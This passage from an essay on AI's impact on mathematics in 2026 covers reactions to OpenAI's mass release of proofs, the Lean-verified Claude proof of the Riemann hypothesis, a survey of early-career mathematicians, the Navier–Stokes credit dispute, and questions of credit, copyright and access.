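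On 9 October Aaronson added a reply to "The Mathocalypse", his post of two days earlier. He imagined the English mathematician G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan, the self-taught genius who sent him pages of unproved formulas, who had asked for them. Aaronson supported pressure on AI companies to behave better, both in mathematics and in how fast they develop AI. But he considered it untenable to ask them not to solve open problems, for three reasons:

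- Nobody had explained how restraint would help the public, as opposed to the careers of some mathematicians.
- Mathematical problems are there for anyone to solve, even a company that people hate.
- Nobody could enforce a ban once these abilities reach everyone with a ChatGPT or Claude subscription.

The last point held up well, because within six weeks a rival company's model had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Even if OpenAI had held back, AI would still have been used on famous problems. The second point is a weaker answer to AGMAI's objection to private models, since only OpenAI could use this model to work on the Hodge conjecture.

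The association appealed to the public interest, arguing that the norms of research keep mathematics trustworthy, but it did not explain why the public would be better off if the 372 problems had stayed open.

Neither Aaronson nor the association could show what most mathematicians thought. Aaronson pointed out that the association's members speak only for themselves. The closest thing to a poll was AGMAI's September survey, and AGMAI reported that "a clear plurality" of respondents supported its recommendations. But they replied before the release, when OpenAI had only announced that it had many results.

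### The snapshot of 8 October

Two days after the release, the blog Proofs and Prompts began collecting short reactions from mathematicians in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), to record the community's "gut feeling". The post listed contributors' names without affiliations or career stages, so that a student's comment would look the same as a professor's.

Tim Santens wrote that the quasi-Riemann hypothesis had seemed like "complete science fiction", and thought that mathematics would have to change enormously whatever one thought of the companies' behaviour. Roman Sauer recognized a favourite trick in OpenAI's solutions of two problems that Sauer considered as far apart as problems can be. The trick replaces a smooth space with a less rigid object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah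 Alpert had extended that work in another paper. Both papers also appeared in the solutions, which Sauer called "deeply creative".

Sauer's comment is more informative than general praise because Sauer knew where the ideas had come from. It suggests that the model could find that a method from recent papers applied somewhere its inventors had not looked. The CM proof's use of ball quotients seems similar.

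The press also focused on the zeta function. The New York Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) opens with a remark by the Rutgers mathematician Alex Kontorovich that a human who had done this would receive "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". Leech and colleagues put at least three of the October results at that level. They also suggested that 6 October may have been the biggest day in the history of mathematics, and linked to posts by several people, including Alpöge.

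### Bryna Kra on rushed proofs

Bryna Kra of Northwestern University, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, gave a written interview to the South Korean newspaper JoongAng Ilbo on 10 October. In August, she had attended a symposium on AI and mathematics at OpenAI's invitation. In the interview, which The Korea Daily published in English, she called the release a tectonic shift but accused AI companies of destroying the "mathematical ecosystem" on which their models had depended.

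Kra's main complaint was that a reader who gets stuck in one of OpenAI's proofs has "no one to ask". Tao acknowledged that the AI's ideas were new but wrote of "deep frustration" for much the same reason. Kra compared famous problems to lighthouses, which show researchers where to go. On this view, the methods people develop while working on these problems are achievements too, and the community cannot absorb hundreds of solutions at once.

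She also criticized OpenAI's haste, saying she would have told a student planning such an announcement to "take more time and be more careful". She was referring to OpenAI's inadequate explanations and to the manuscripts it had withdrawn, probably the three Hodge manuscripts with the sign error.

Her advice would have been sound for those three, since a few weeks of private review might well have caught the mistake. The case for delay is weaker for the CM manuscript, in which nobody has reported an error.

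### Extra homework

By late October, discussion had shifted from the shock of the release to the work it had created. In *AI is shaking up the field of mathematics. But what comes next?*, Brumfiel (2026) reported for NPR on 21 October that AI-written proofs had left mathematicians with "a lot of extra homework".

About 420 of the manuscripts had no Lean proof of their main result, so people had to check them by reading. If one careful reading took a specialist two weeks, reading them all once would take one person about 16 years. Mathematicians could share that work, but not evenly, because many people can check an argument about networks while few know all the specialties behind the CM proof.

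On 27 October theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the mathematical social network Mathstodon, quoted a new request from AGMAI, which complained that OpenAI was withholding a result. OpenAI had delayed the release until its Lean formalization was complete and had asked certain scientists to lead the work on it. AGMAI respected those scientists but wanted everyone to have the same access. Since the formalization was now finished, it saw "no scientific reason for delaying the release any further". The quoted passage does not name the result, but it cannot be the CM theorem, which was already public and had no complete Lean proof.

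The Association for Human Mathematics objected to a large number of results that nobody had worked through, but this request shows that AGMAI wanted the results out quickly so that everyone could start studying them at the same time.

### The Royal Society meeting

Mathematicians filled a room at the Royal Society in London in late October to discuss the future of their profession. In *Will AI kill off the mathematician?*, Ball (2026) describes them as "shellshocked". James Maynard of Oxford, a leading expert on prime numbers, called the quasi-Riemann result the most important in analytic number theory for a century and predicted a "golden age of mathematical discovery". Timothy Gowers asked what people should do "if AI no longer needs mathematicians". The audience applauded when someone accused the AI companies of acting in bad faith.

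Another speaker likened OpenAI's documents to the undigested notebooks of a mathematical genius. Ramanujan's notebooks contained thousands of formulas, mostly without proofs. Mathematicians spent decades proving them and discovered a great deal in the process, so the comparison is partly favorable. OpenAI's manuscripts do contain proofs, but Ramanujan worked with Hardy for several years and could answer some of his questions, the kind of exchange that Kra and Tao found missing in October.

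Ball's article appeared on 11 November and mentioned in passing that the full Riemann hypothesis "has yet to fall". It fell nine days later.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

when the real part of the complex number s is greater than 1, and a standard procedure extends it to all other values of s except 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. All its other zeros have real parts between 0 and 1. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that they all have real part exactly ½. Riemann looked briefly for a proof and then set the question aside.

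The zeros control how evenly the primes are spread. A simple formula estimates the number of primes up to x. If no zero has a real part greater than θ, the formula's error is at most about x^θ, ignoring factors that grow much more slowly. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls that AI had already shown that the zeros lie within 3/8 of the line with real part ½, which gives θ = 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis gives θ = ½. For the roughly 10³⁸ primes below 10⁴⁰, the error is therefore at most about 10³⁵ with θ = 7/8 and 10²⁰ with θ = ½.

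Aaronson mentioned the 3/8 result at a dinner on 19 November, when someone asked whether AI would need several more years to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The next morning Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who had found a proof of the hypothesis with Claude, posted a four-page paper about it. The proof is a Lean file of 17.4 million lines. It also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function that describe, for example, how many primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9.

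Quanta Magazine reports that Tristan Buckmaster, who works with Alpöge, sent the paper to Scott Armstrong, a mathematical physicist at the Sorbonne. Armstrong asked whether there was a Lean verification, heard that there was, and made the news public by posting a screenshot online with almost no comment. Nobody had refereed the paper, but the Lean verification let Armstrong take it seriously without having to follow the proof.

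### One day of checking

Experts in Lean began to check the file within hours. Their work had several stages, because an error in Lean's own software or a trick in the file could make a false proof look correct:

1. They ran the whole file through Lean. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology finished first, shortly before noon. Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University finished a few hours later.
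2. Sutherland then repeated the check with a variant of Lean. A proof that exploits a bug in one version is unlikely to pass in another.
3. They started Comparator, to make sure that the file had not redefined a key term. This took longer because the tool cannot divide its work among several processors.

The Lean community certified the proof on 21 November, the day after its release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, also reports the verification. A version of only 76,000 lines appeared on 25 November. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes computer checks that confirmed both versions.

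A manuscript posted the same day shows how unusual this speed was. Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, released a 940-page proposed proof of the generalized hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had used no AI. Brian Conrad had been examining it for months, and Vakil had hoped to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish it before any announcement. Many number theorists withheld judgement because an earlier attempt by Masullo had failed. Mowshowitz reports that Masullo himself says the new manuscript is far from ready.

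### Celebration and complaint

Some mathematicians complained that the Riemann proof taught them nothing. Maksym Radziwill of New York University told Quanta Magazine that the four-page paper contained "nonsensical statements" and that a proof in Lean code does not answer at all the question of why the theorem is true. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede define a proof as something that people can share and understand and that gives them insight. By their definition, Alpöge's file is not a proof.

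That definition fits much of what mathematicians value, but De Toffoli and Duede observe that human proofs often have gaps and small mistakes. Under the definition, a flawed argument that people can read could count as a proof when a complete and correct but unreadable one could not. It seems clearer to call the Lean file a proof and add that nobody yet understands it. Nobody has found a gap in it, and the conclusion that the Riemann hypothesis is true does not depend on anyone finding the reasons enlightening.

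In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) compares the event to "Move 37" in the 2016 match between Go champion Lee Sedol and the program AlphaGo. Commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win. Go players could study the move afterwards because they could see the whole board. Mathematicians will need a much more readable version of the Riemann proof before they can learn from it in the same way.

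Others were more interested in what the proof meant for AI. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about advanced AI for decades, as calling the Riemann hypothesis the one result that people had named in advance as a warning sign. According to Yudkowsky, forecasters still expected the proof in 2035 a week before it appeared. He argued that the same methods should work for anything one can test reliably, including improving AI itself.

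The Clay Institute has yet to decide whether the proof qualifies for its prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, explained that the rules came from "a pre-AI era" (Forshaw, 2026, *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*).

### NPR's "century-old" problem

NPR covered the Riemann proof from the start. On 21 November it carried an Associated Press story, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), which describes the announcement as the second of its kind in recent months. Geoff Brumfiel, who had reported on the extra homework in October, wrote about AI and mathematics again on 26 November and, in *Did AI just solve a century-old math problem?* (2026), on 28 November.

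The headline almost certainly refers to the Riemann hypothesis, though it does not name the problem. The report came eight days after Alpöge's announcement and more than seven weeks after OpenAI's release. "Century-old" also fits Riemann's problem better than Hodge's, and no one had announced a solution of the full Hodge conjecture for mathematicians to investigate.

Readers could still easily have connected the report with OpenAI. The Financial Times published its article on the CM theorem the same week, and both stories were about an AI company, a Clay prize problem and a proof that experts were struggling to read. OpenAI had also proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis in October, so people already associated the company with the Riemann hypothesis.

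The Lean community had answered the question in NPR's headline a week before it appeared, by certifying the Riemann proof. Mathematicians were still trying to understand how that proof worked, and they did not yet know whether the proof of the CM theorem was correct.

### The two proofs side by side

| | CM theorem | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| What it settles | One family of varieties | The full conjecture and a generalization |
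| Text for human readers | A manuscript of about 3,900 lines of source code | A four-page paper |
| Lean proof | None complete | 17.4 million lines, then 76,000 |
| Checking so far | No public record of a full check | Several independent computer checks |
| Main task for readers | Confirm the steps | Find out why it works |

The lengths are hard to compare directly because a formal version of the CM proof would be much longer than the manuscript. The first Riemann file was also far longer than necessary, since the second, at 76,000 lines, was about 230 times shorter. Even the second would fill about 1,500 printed pages at 50 lines per page.

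The CM proof is much easier to read than the other proof. It is an ordinary mathematical paper, and most of its tools are familiar to specialists. Alpöge's attempts to get a readable account of the other proof from Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Quanta Magazine. The magazine reported on 20 November that nobody yet understood that proof's many steps.

The Riemann proof is much more certain because it has passed Lean's checks, so a number theorist who only needs a true statement can use the Riemann hypothesis with more confidence than the CM theorem. The CM manuscript would be more useful to a geometer looking for ideas to extend.

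The Riemann proof also makes a formal proof of the CM theorem look more achievable. A model that can write 17 million lines of correct Lean could probably supply much of the background that the CM argument needs. The harder part to trust would be the statement. Lean's library already contains the Riemann hypothesis in a very short form:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
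    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, the statement is that if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is ½. A mathematician can compare this with Riemann's conjecture in a few minutes. The same comparison would take much longer for the CM theorem, because its statement depends on many more definitions.

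## Jobs, credit and ownership

Someone can accept that the CM theorem is true and still object to how it was proved. Many mathematicians fear for their jobs, want credit for the ideas that AI systems reuse, and dislike depending on models that a few companies control. The evidence so far is much better on credit and access than on jobs.

### A survey of students and postdocs

Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three early-career mathematicians at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked others at their stage how AI had changed their plans. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) reports answers from 268 people at nearly 60 institutions. About 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdocs, who hold temporary research jobs after a doctorate. Most worked in pure mathematics, and most were in the United States.

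Of the 266 people who answered, 186 (69.9%) said they had become less likely to continue in academic mathematics over the last couple of months.

This figure shows how many people became less confident, but not by how much. A fall from 90% to 85% counts the same as a fall from 90% to 10%. The question also didn't mention a cause, although in a survey about AI most people probably had AI in mind. The three sent an online form through departmental mailing lists, word of mouth and group chats, so people who were worried may have been more likely to reply. They call the survey "an informal temperature check" and warn against treating it as rigorous data.

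The survey opened on 17 September, nine days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, and closed on 8 October. Almost everyone answered before the release of 6 October, so the 70% is not a reaction to the CM theorem or the results published with it. The release may well have made people gloomier, but the survey cannot show whether it did.

### Hiring, funding and thesis topics

There are no hiring figures yet to confirm these fears. American universities usually advertise permanent posts in mathematics in the autumn and make offers over the winter, so the first full hiring season since the AI results of 2026 is still under way.

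In the random half of respondents' written comments that Brandenberger and colleagues published, one respondent imagined a university administrator choosing between $2,000 of AI tokens for a professor and $40,000 a year for a postdoc. The prices are realistic. OpenAI's ten August results cost about $2,000 in tokens. By Leech and colleagues' estimates, $40,000 would pay for roughly 4 to 40 results like October's, even with a similar allowance for failed attempts. But a postdoc also teaches, checks other people's proofs and may train the next generation of specialists. Another respondent found it equally plausible that universities would need more mathematicians to keep up with what AI produces.

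The comments about research topics are stronger evidence, because they describe things that have already happened:

- One respondent had been put off at least two projects by the risk of spending two months on a problem that an AI then solves in one attempt.
- Another had seen collaborators lose papers to AI results on non-sofic groups and on percolation, the study of how connections form in random networks.
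- A third had been stuck for weeks because an AI-written paper overlapped with an ongoing project, and none of its human authors could explain it clearly.

Some researchers now share less. One no longer wants to list open problems or future directions in a paper, since a reader could give them to an AI. Another thinks that partial results have become unpublishable because someone may quickly post a full solution.

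Li's proof of the Hodge conjecture for powers of CM fourfolds appeared in September, and within weeks OpenAI's theorem covered the same varieties and many more. Li's result keeps some value because it does not depend on OpenAI's manuscript, which still needs checking. A student who had only planned a thesis on the next few cases would have been worse off, with no proof yet to publish.

Established mathematicians share some of these worries. The Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin warned that the October release could disrupt research and discourage young scholars, according to IBTimes UK's *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research* (2026). Students also need problems that are easy enough to learn on. One respondent's first paper came from a tedious calculation that an older student needed done. The respondent learned a lot from it and gained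 a mentor. An AI could do the calculation now, but the respondent urged supervisors to keep giving students such projects.

In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász says he fears for mathematicians' jobs, but that this is no reason to keep AI away from open problems. He argues that if AI could find a cure for cancer in a few weeks, hardly anyone would want researchers to work without AI for the sake of their own understanding. Juhász thinks mathematical problems also matter to the public, and that solving them usually leads to deeper questions.

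This is a good argument against reserving problems for people. But many respondents want to know whether universities will keep paying people to study the deeper questions, and it doesn't show that they will. The October release has created work, since hundreds of its manuscripts need careful reading, but someone would have to fund that work for it to provide jobs. One respondent doubted that anyone would pay for explaining proofs on a large scale. OpenAI has promised workshops and conferences, which help people who already have posts more than people who need one.

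### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The most heated argument about credit began in September, when two teams announced related results about 12 hours apart. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working together privately for about a year. They were using several AI models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, to extend Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa's strategy for making a fluid's motion break down under an outside force. In mid-August they found a proof that a smooth force can cause this breakdown in a frictionless fluid, and a week later they had verified it in Lean.

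They were still rewriting the AI's barely readable text when, according to Buckmaster, Alpöge received tips that OpenAI had heard of their progress. They published just before midnight on 7 September, and OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof the next day.

Buckmaster gave most of the credit to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa rather than to either team, writing that the basic idea came from them. Scientific American quotes his view that "Luis Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal". Córdoba told the magazine that he and Martínez-Zoroa were "a little bit in shock".

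OpenAI recognized that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve the Euler problem with a force. It said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public, and that the proofs differ significantly. The main text of the announcement names neither Córdoba nor Martínez-Zoroa, although Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on their work.

Buckmaster suspected that OpenAI had heard more than a rumour, because hardly anyone else was trying to break the equations with a smooth force. But OpenAI says it assigned agents to every version of the prize problem, including those with a force, and these agents could have found Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers in their stored copy of the internet. If they did, OpenAI owes those two credit whether or not it learned anything from Buckmaster and Alpöge. Even the rumour alone was useful, because it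 suggested that a solution was within reach.

The two sides also disagree about a call on 6 September. Buckmaster says that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, twice said he wanted Alpöge removed from authorship. In The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck replies that he never asked to remove Alpöge from authorship of Alpöge's own work. He says they were discussing a rewritten version of OpenAI's proof with Buckmaster as lead author, and that he thought an Anthropic employee should not be an author of OpenAI's work. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because Buckmaster could have meant the Navier–Stokes paper, while Bubeck's denial is about the Euler paper.

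Buckmaster also says that after he threatened to go public, he was asked why he would ruin his career. Bubeck apologized for an "extremely poor choice of words". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the team had acted with integrity. No independent body has examined the calls and messages.

Bubeck's first message to Alpöge said the proof was made "with very little human input". Buckmaster says this turned out to be untrue. OpenAI's own description supports Buckmaster, since it says staff moved agents between problems and passed useful ideas from one group to another. Bubeck says nobody on the team knew enough about fluid dynamics to contribute to the mathematics itself, which could also be true.

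Juhász argues that people should separate competition from attribution and the handling of ideas shared in confidence. Mathematicians have always raced each other, and Juhász says they scoop each other more often than they like to admit. On this view, OpenAI did nothing unusual by working on a problem after hearing that a rival had solved it, but using the rival's unpublished ideas would be a separate issue.

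The economist Dean Baker compares that to attending a colleague's seminar, adding the last step and claiming the result. In *AI Didn’t Steal the Mathematician’s Work, Sam Altman Did* (2026), he cannot say whether OpenAI did anything like this, but argues that such behaviour would undermine openness in science. He says a decent colleague would take the missing step to the speaker first. OpenAI did approach Buckmaster and Alpöge before its announcement, but only after finishing its own proof.

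### What OpenAI changed in October

OpenAI had already endorsed honest attribution in August, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems*. Its practice in that release was uneven. Stephen Miller, whose argument reappeared in the sphere-packing proof, accused the company of research misconduct. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge told Scientific American that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas behind the result on non-sofic groups, but he blamed the company's publicity for exaggerating. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians.

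The procedures for citing and revising the October manuscripts let OpenAI add a missing reference when someone points it out. Mathematicians still have to find the missing references, and OpenAI announced no minimum standard for searching the literature before publication.

In *Cited by AGI*, DePue counts 16,576 references in the manuscripts to the work of 9,399 human authors, or about 23 references per manuscript. James Milne, whose theorems connect the CM case to the Tate conjecture, appears 92 times across 53 manuscripts, and Deligne appears 78 times across 49. These counts don't show whether a manuscript credits the right person for each idea. Miller's complaint was about one argument, so a long bibliography would not have resolved it.

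### Whose ideas the Hodge proof uses

The CM manuscript credits earlier work by Hazama, André, Milne, and Gao and Ullmo in the first part of its argument. The construction of the cycles also relies on older ideas, including Kudla and Millson's use of theta series and Lieberman's theorem.

Judging the credit fully would require tracing every step of the proof to its source. A preprint of 1 December attempted this for the Riemann proof. According to *Who owns the embedding of your mathematics?* (Dehaye, 2026), the preprint examined 58 steps and found an earlier documented technique behind each one and, for 48 of them, an earlier argument that already made the whole inference.

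No such study of the CM proof seems to exist. One would be most useful for the step that keeps the integral from becoming zero, because Xie found no precedent for that step but did not search exhaustively. If there is a precedent, its author deserves credit for what now looks like the proof's most original idea.

Citations in later papers will also affect who gets credit. Broe and Jiang cite the CM manuscript without an author, because it lists none. A number theorist who cites only this manuscript gives no credit to André or Hazama, whose reductions prepared the way for it, though citing their papers too would take one more line.

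### Who can own a theorem

No one can own the CM theorem. Copyright protects the wording of a text, and the TRIPS agreement, the main international treaty on the subject, excludes "mathematical concepts as such". Patent law generally excludes pure mathematics too, although inventions that use it can be patented. Dongryul Kim therefore doesn't need OpenAI's permission to use the theorem, and OpenAI could not charge for it.

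Competitors have the same freedom. According to Dehaye, Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis uses an ingredient from an OpenAI manuscript on Siegel zeros, which are possible exceptions to the generalized Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI's publication thus helped Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, prove a more famous theorem about six weeks later.

The text of the CM manuscript may not be protected by copyright in the United States. A federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 that American copyright requires a human author, so a text written by a model is protected only where people contributed enough of their own work. This should make it easier for volunteers to publish improved versions of OpenAI's manuscripts.

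### Papers and private chats as training data

Training a model raises a separate legal question because it involves copying whole texts. Fortune (2024) reported that copyright holders had sued OpenAI and many of its competitors over this copying. In 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic's training on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Other courts may rule differently.

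One survey respondent wanted to make papers free to read without consenting to AI training on them, and asked for different licences on arXiv, the website where mathematicians post their work. A new licence would help only where training requires permission. Many authors also sign their copyright over to a journal, so any payment for training might go to the publisher.

Copyright law would not settle the arguments about credit either, because a model that learns a technique from a paper and explains it in new words has not copied the protected text. Miller's and Buckmaster's complaints about attribution therefore rest mainly on research customs, which journals, employers and colleagues enforce.

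Unpublished work is more sensitive. Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex throughout their project. OpenAI said that no one accessed specific user data to solve Navier–Stokes. It said it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, but considered this unlikely. Smithsonian Magazine quotes another statement, apparently from OpenAI, that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the last two months could not have influenced the system, even through training. If that is correct, it rules out influence from his prompts during the August breakthrough, but not from those earlier in the collaboration.

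Andreas Thom of Dresden, whose 2019 paper contributed to the result on non-sofic groups, has a similar complaint. Notebookcheck reports that Thom and a colleague had spent months working on related problems in ChatGPT. After the August announcement, Thom asked OpenAI whether those chats had entered its training data and whether the system could access them. He quotes OpenAI's reply as a single line saying that this did not happen. In hindsight, Thom calls the answer dishonest because it addressed only direct access to the chats.

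Neither case shows that private chats contributed to a proof. The Next Web lists facts that would help settle Buckmaster's case: which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on that data, and what the agents' logs contain.

Dehaye, a former number theorist who now works on data rights, wants mathematicians to investigate for themselves. European data protection law lets people demand a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Dehaye has helped Uber drivers do this, then pooled and analysed the answers to work out how the company's algorithms set their pay. Thom, who works in Germany, could use the same law to ask what OpenAI kept. The answer might not reveal what a model had learned from the chats, especially if OpenAI had removed the names first.

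### Access and influence

Ana Caraiani, a mathematics professor at Imperial College London, told the Financial Times she was worried about technology companies' growing influence over scientific institutions. According to Life.ru's summary, she also fears greater inequality among researchers. She regards the Riemann proof as largely a human achievement, because the AI relied on mathematical structures that people had created. Dehaye's account of the 58 steps supports this view, though finding the right combination of known techniques was still an achievement.

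Mathematicians had raised some of these concerns before OpenAI's summer results. In June, *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* (Sloman, 2026) covered the Leiden Declaration, which proposes rules for AI in mathematics. noze reports that the International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and that its five listed risks include missing attribution and dependence on closed commercial systems.

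The companies already influence where mathematicians work. In July, a few hours after receiving a Fields Medal, Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was joining OpenAI, where he has said he will work on safety. *As mathematicians grapple with AI, divisions are multiplying* (Allison, 2026) also quotes the computer scientist Joshua Grochow, who thinks mathematics is valuable to AI companies as publicity. If a company can solve the hardest intellectual problems, the public may believe that it can solve anything. That gives companies a reason to prefer famous conjectures, even when specialists would find other problems more useful.

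Access is unequal even for ordinary AI subscriptions. Of the 181 survey respondents who answered a question about how they paid for AI, 62% paid at least part of the cost themselves, 23% had access through a department or university, and 12% received it free from an AI company. One respondent feared that the job market would become a struggle between people who can afford the most powerful models and people who cannot.

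The strongest models are not for sale, and access to them can depend on personal connections. Bubeck says Buckmaster and Alpöge acknowledged using internal Anthropic models for their Euler proof. He also says he wanted to offer them OpenAI's internal model so they could try to extend their work from Euler to Navier–Stokes themselves, but did not know how to give it to a rival's employee. The published accounts mention no similar offer to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

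Cheap public models can also reduce inequality. One respondent found AI at least as helpful as an adviser. Another, a non-native speaker, used AI to learn how people usually phrase things and no longer had to wait to meet an expert to understand a paper. Such help matters most to students with few experts nearby, but it does not let them compete for a famous problem with someone who has a stronger model months before its release.
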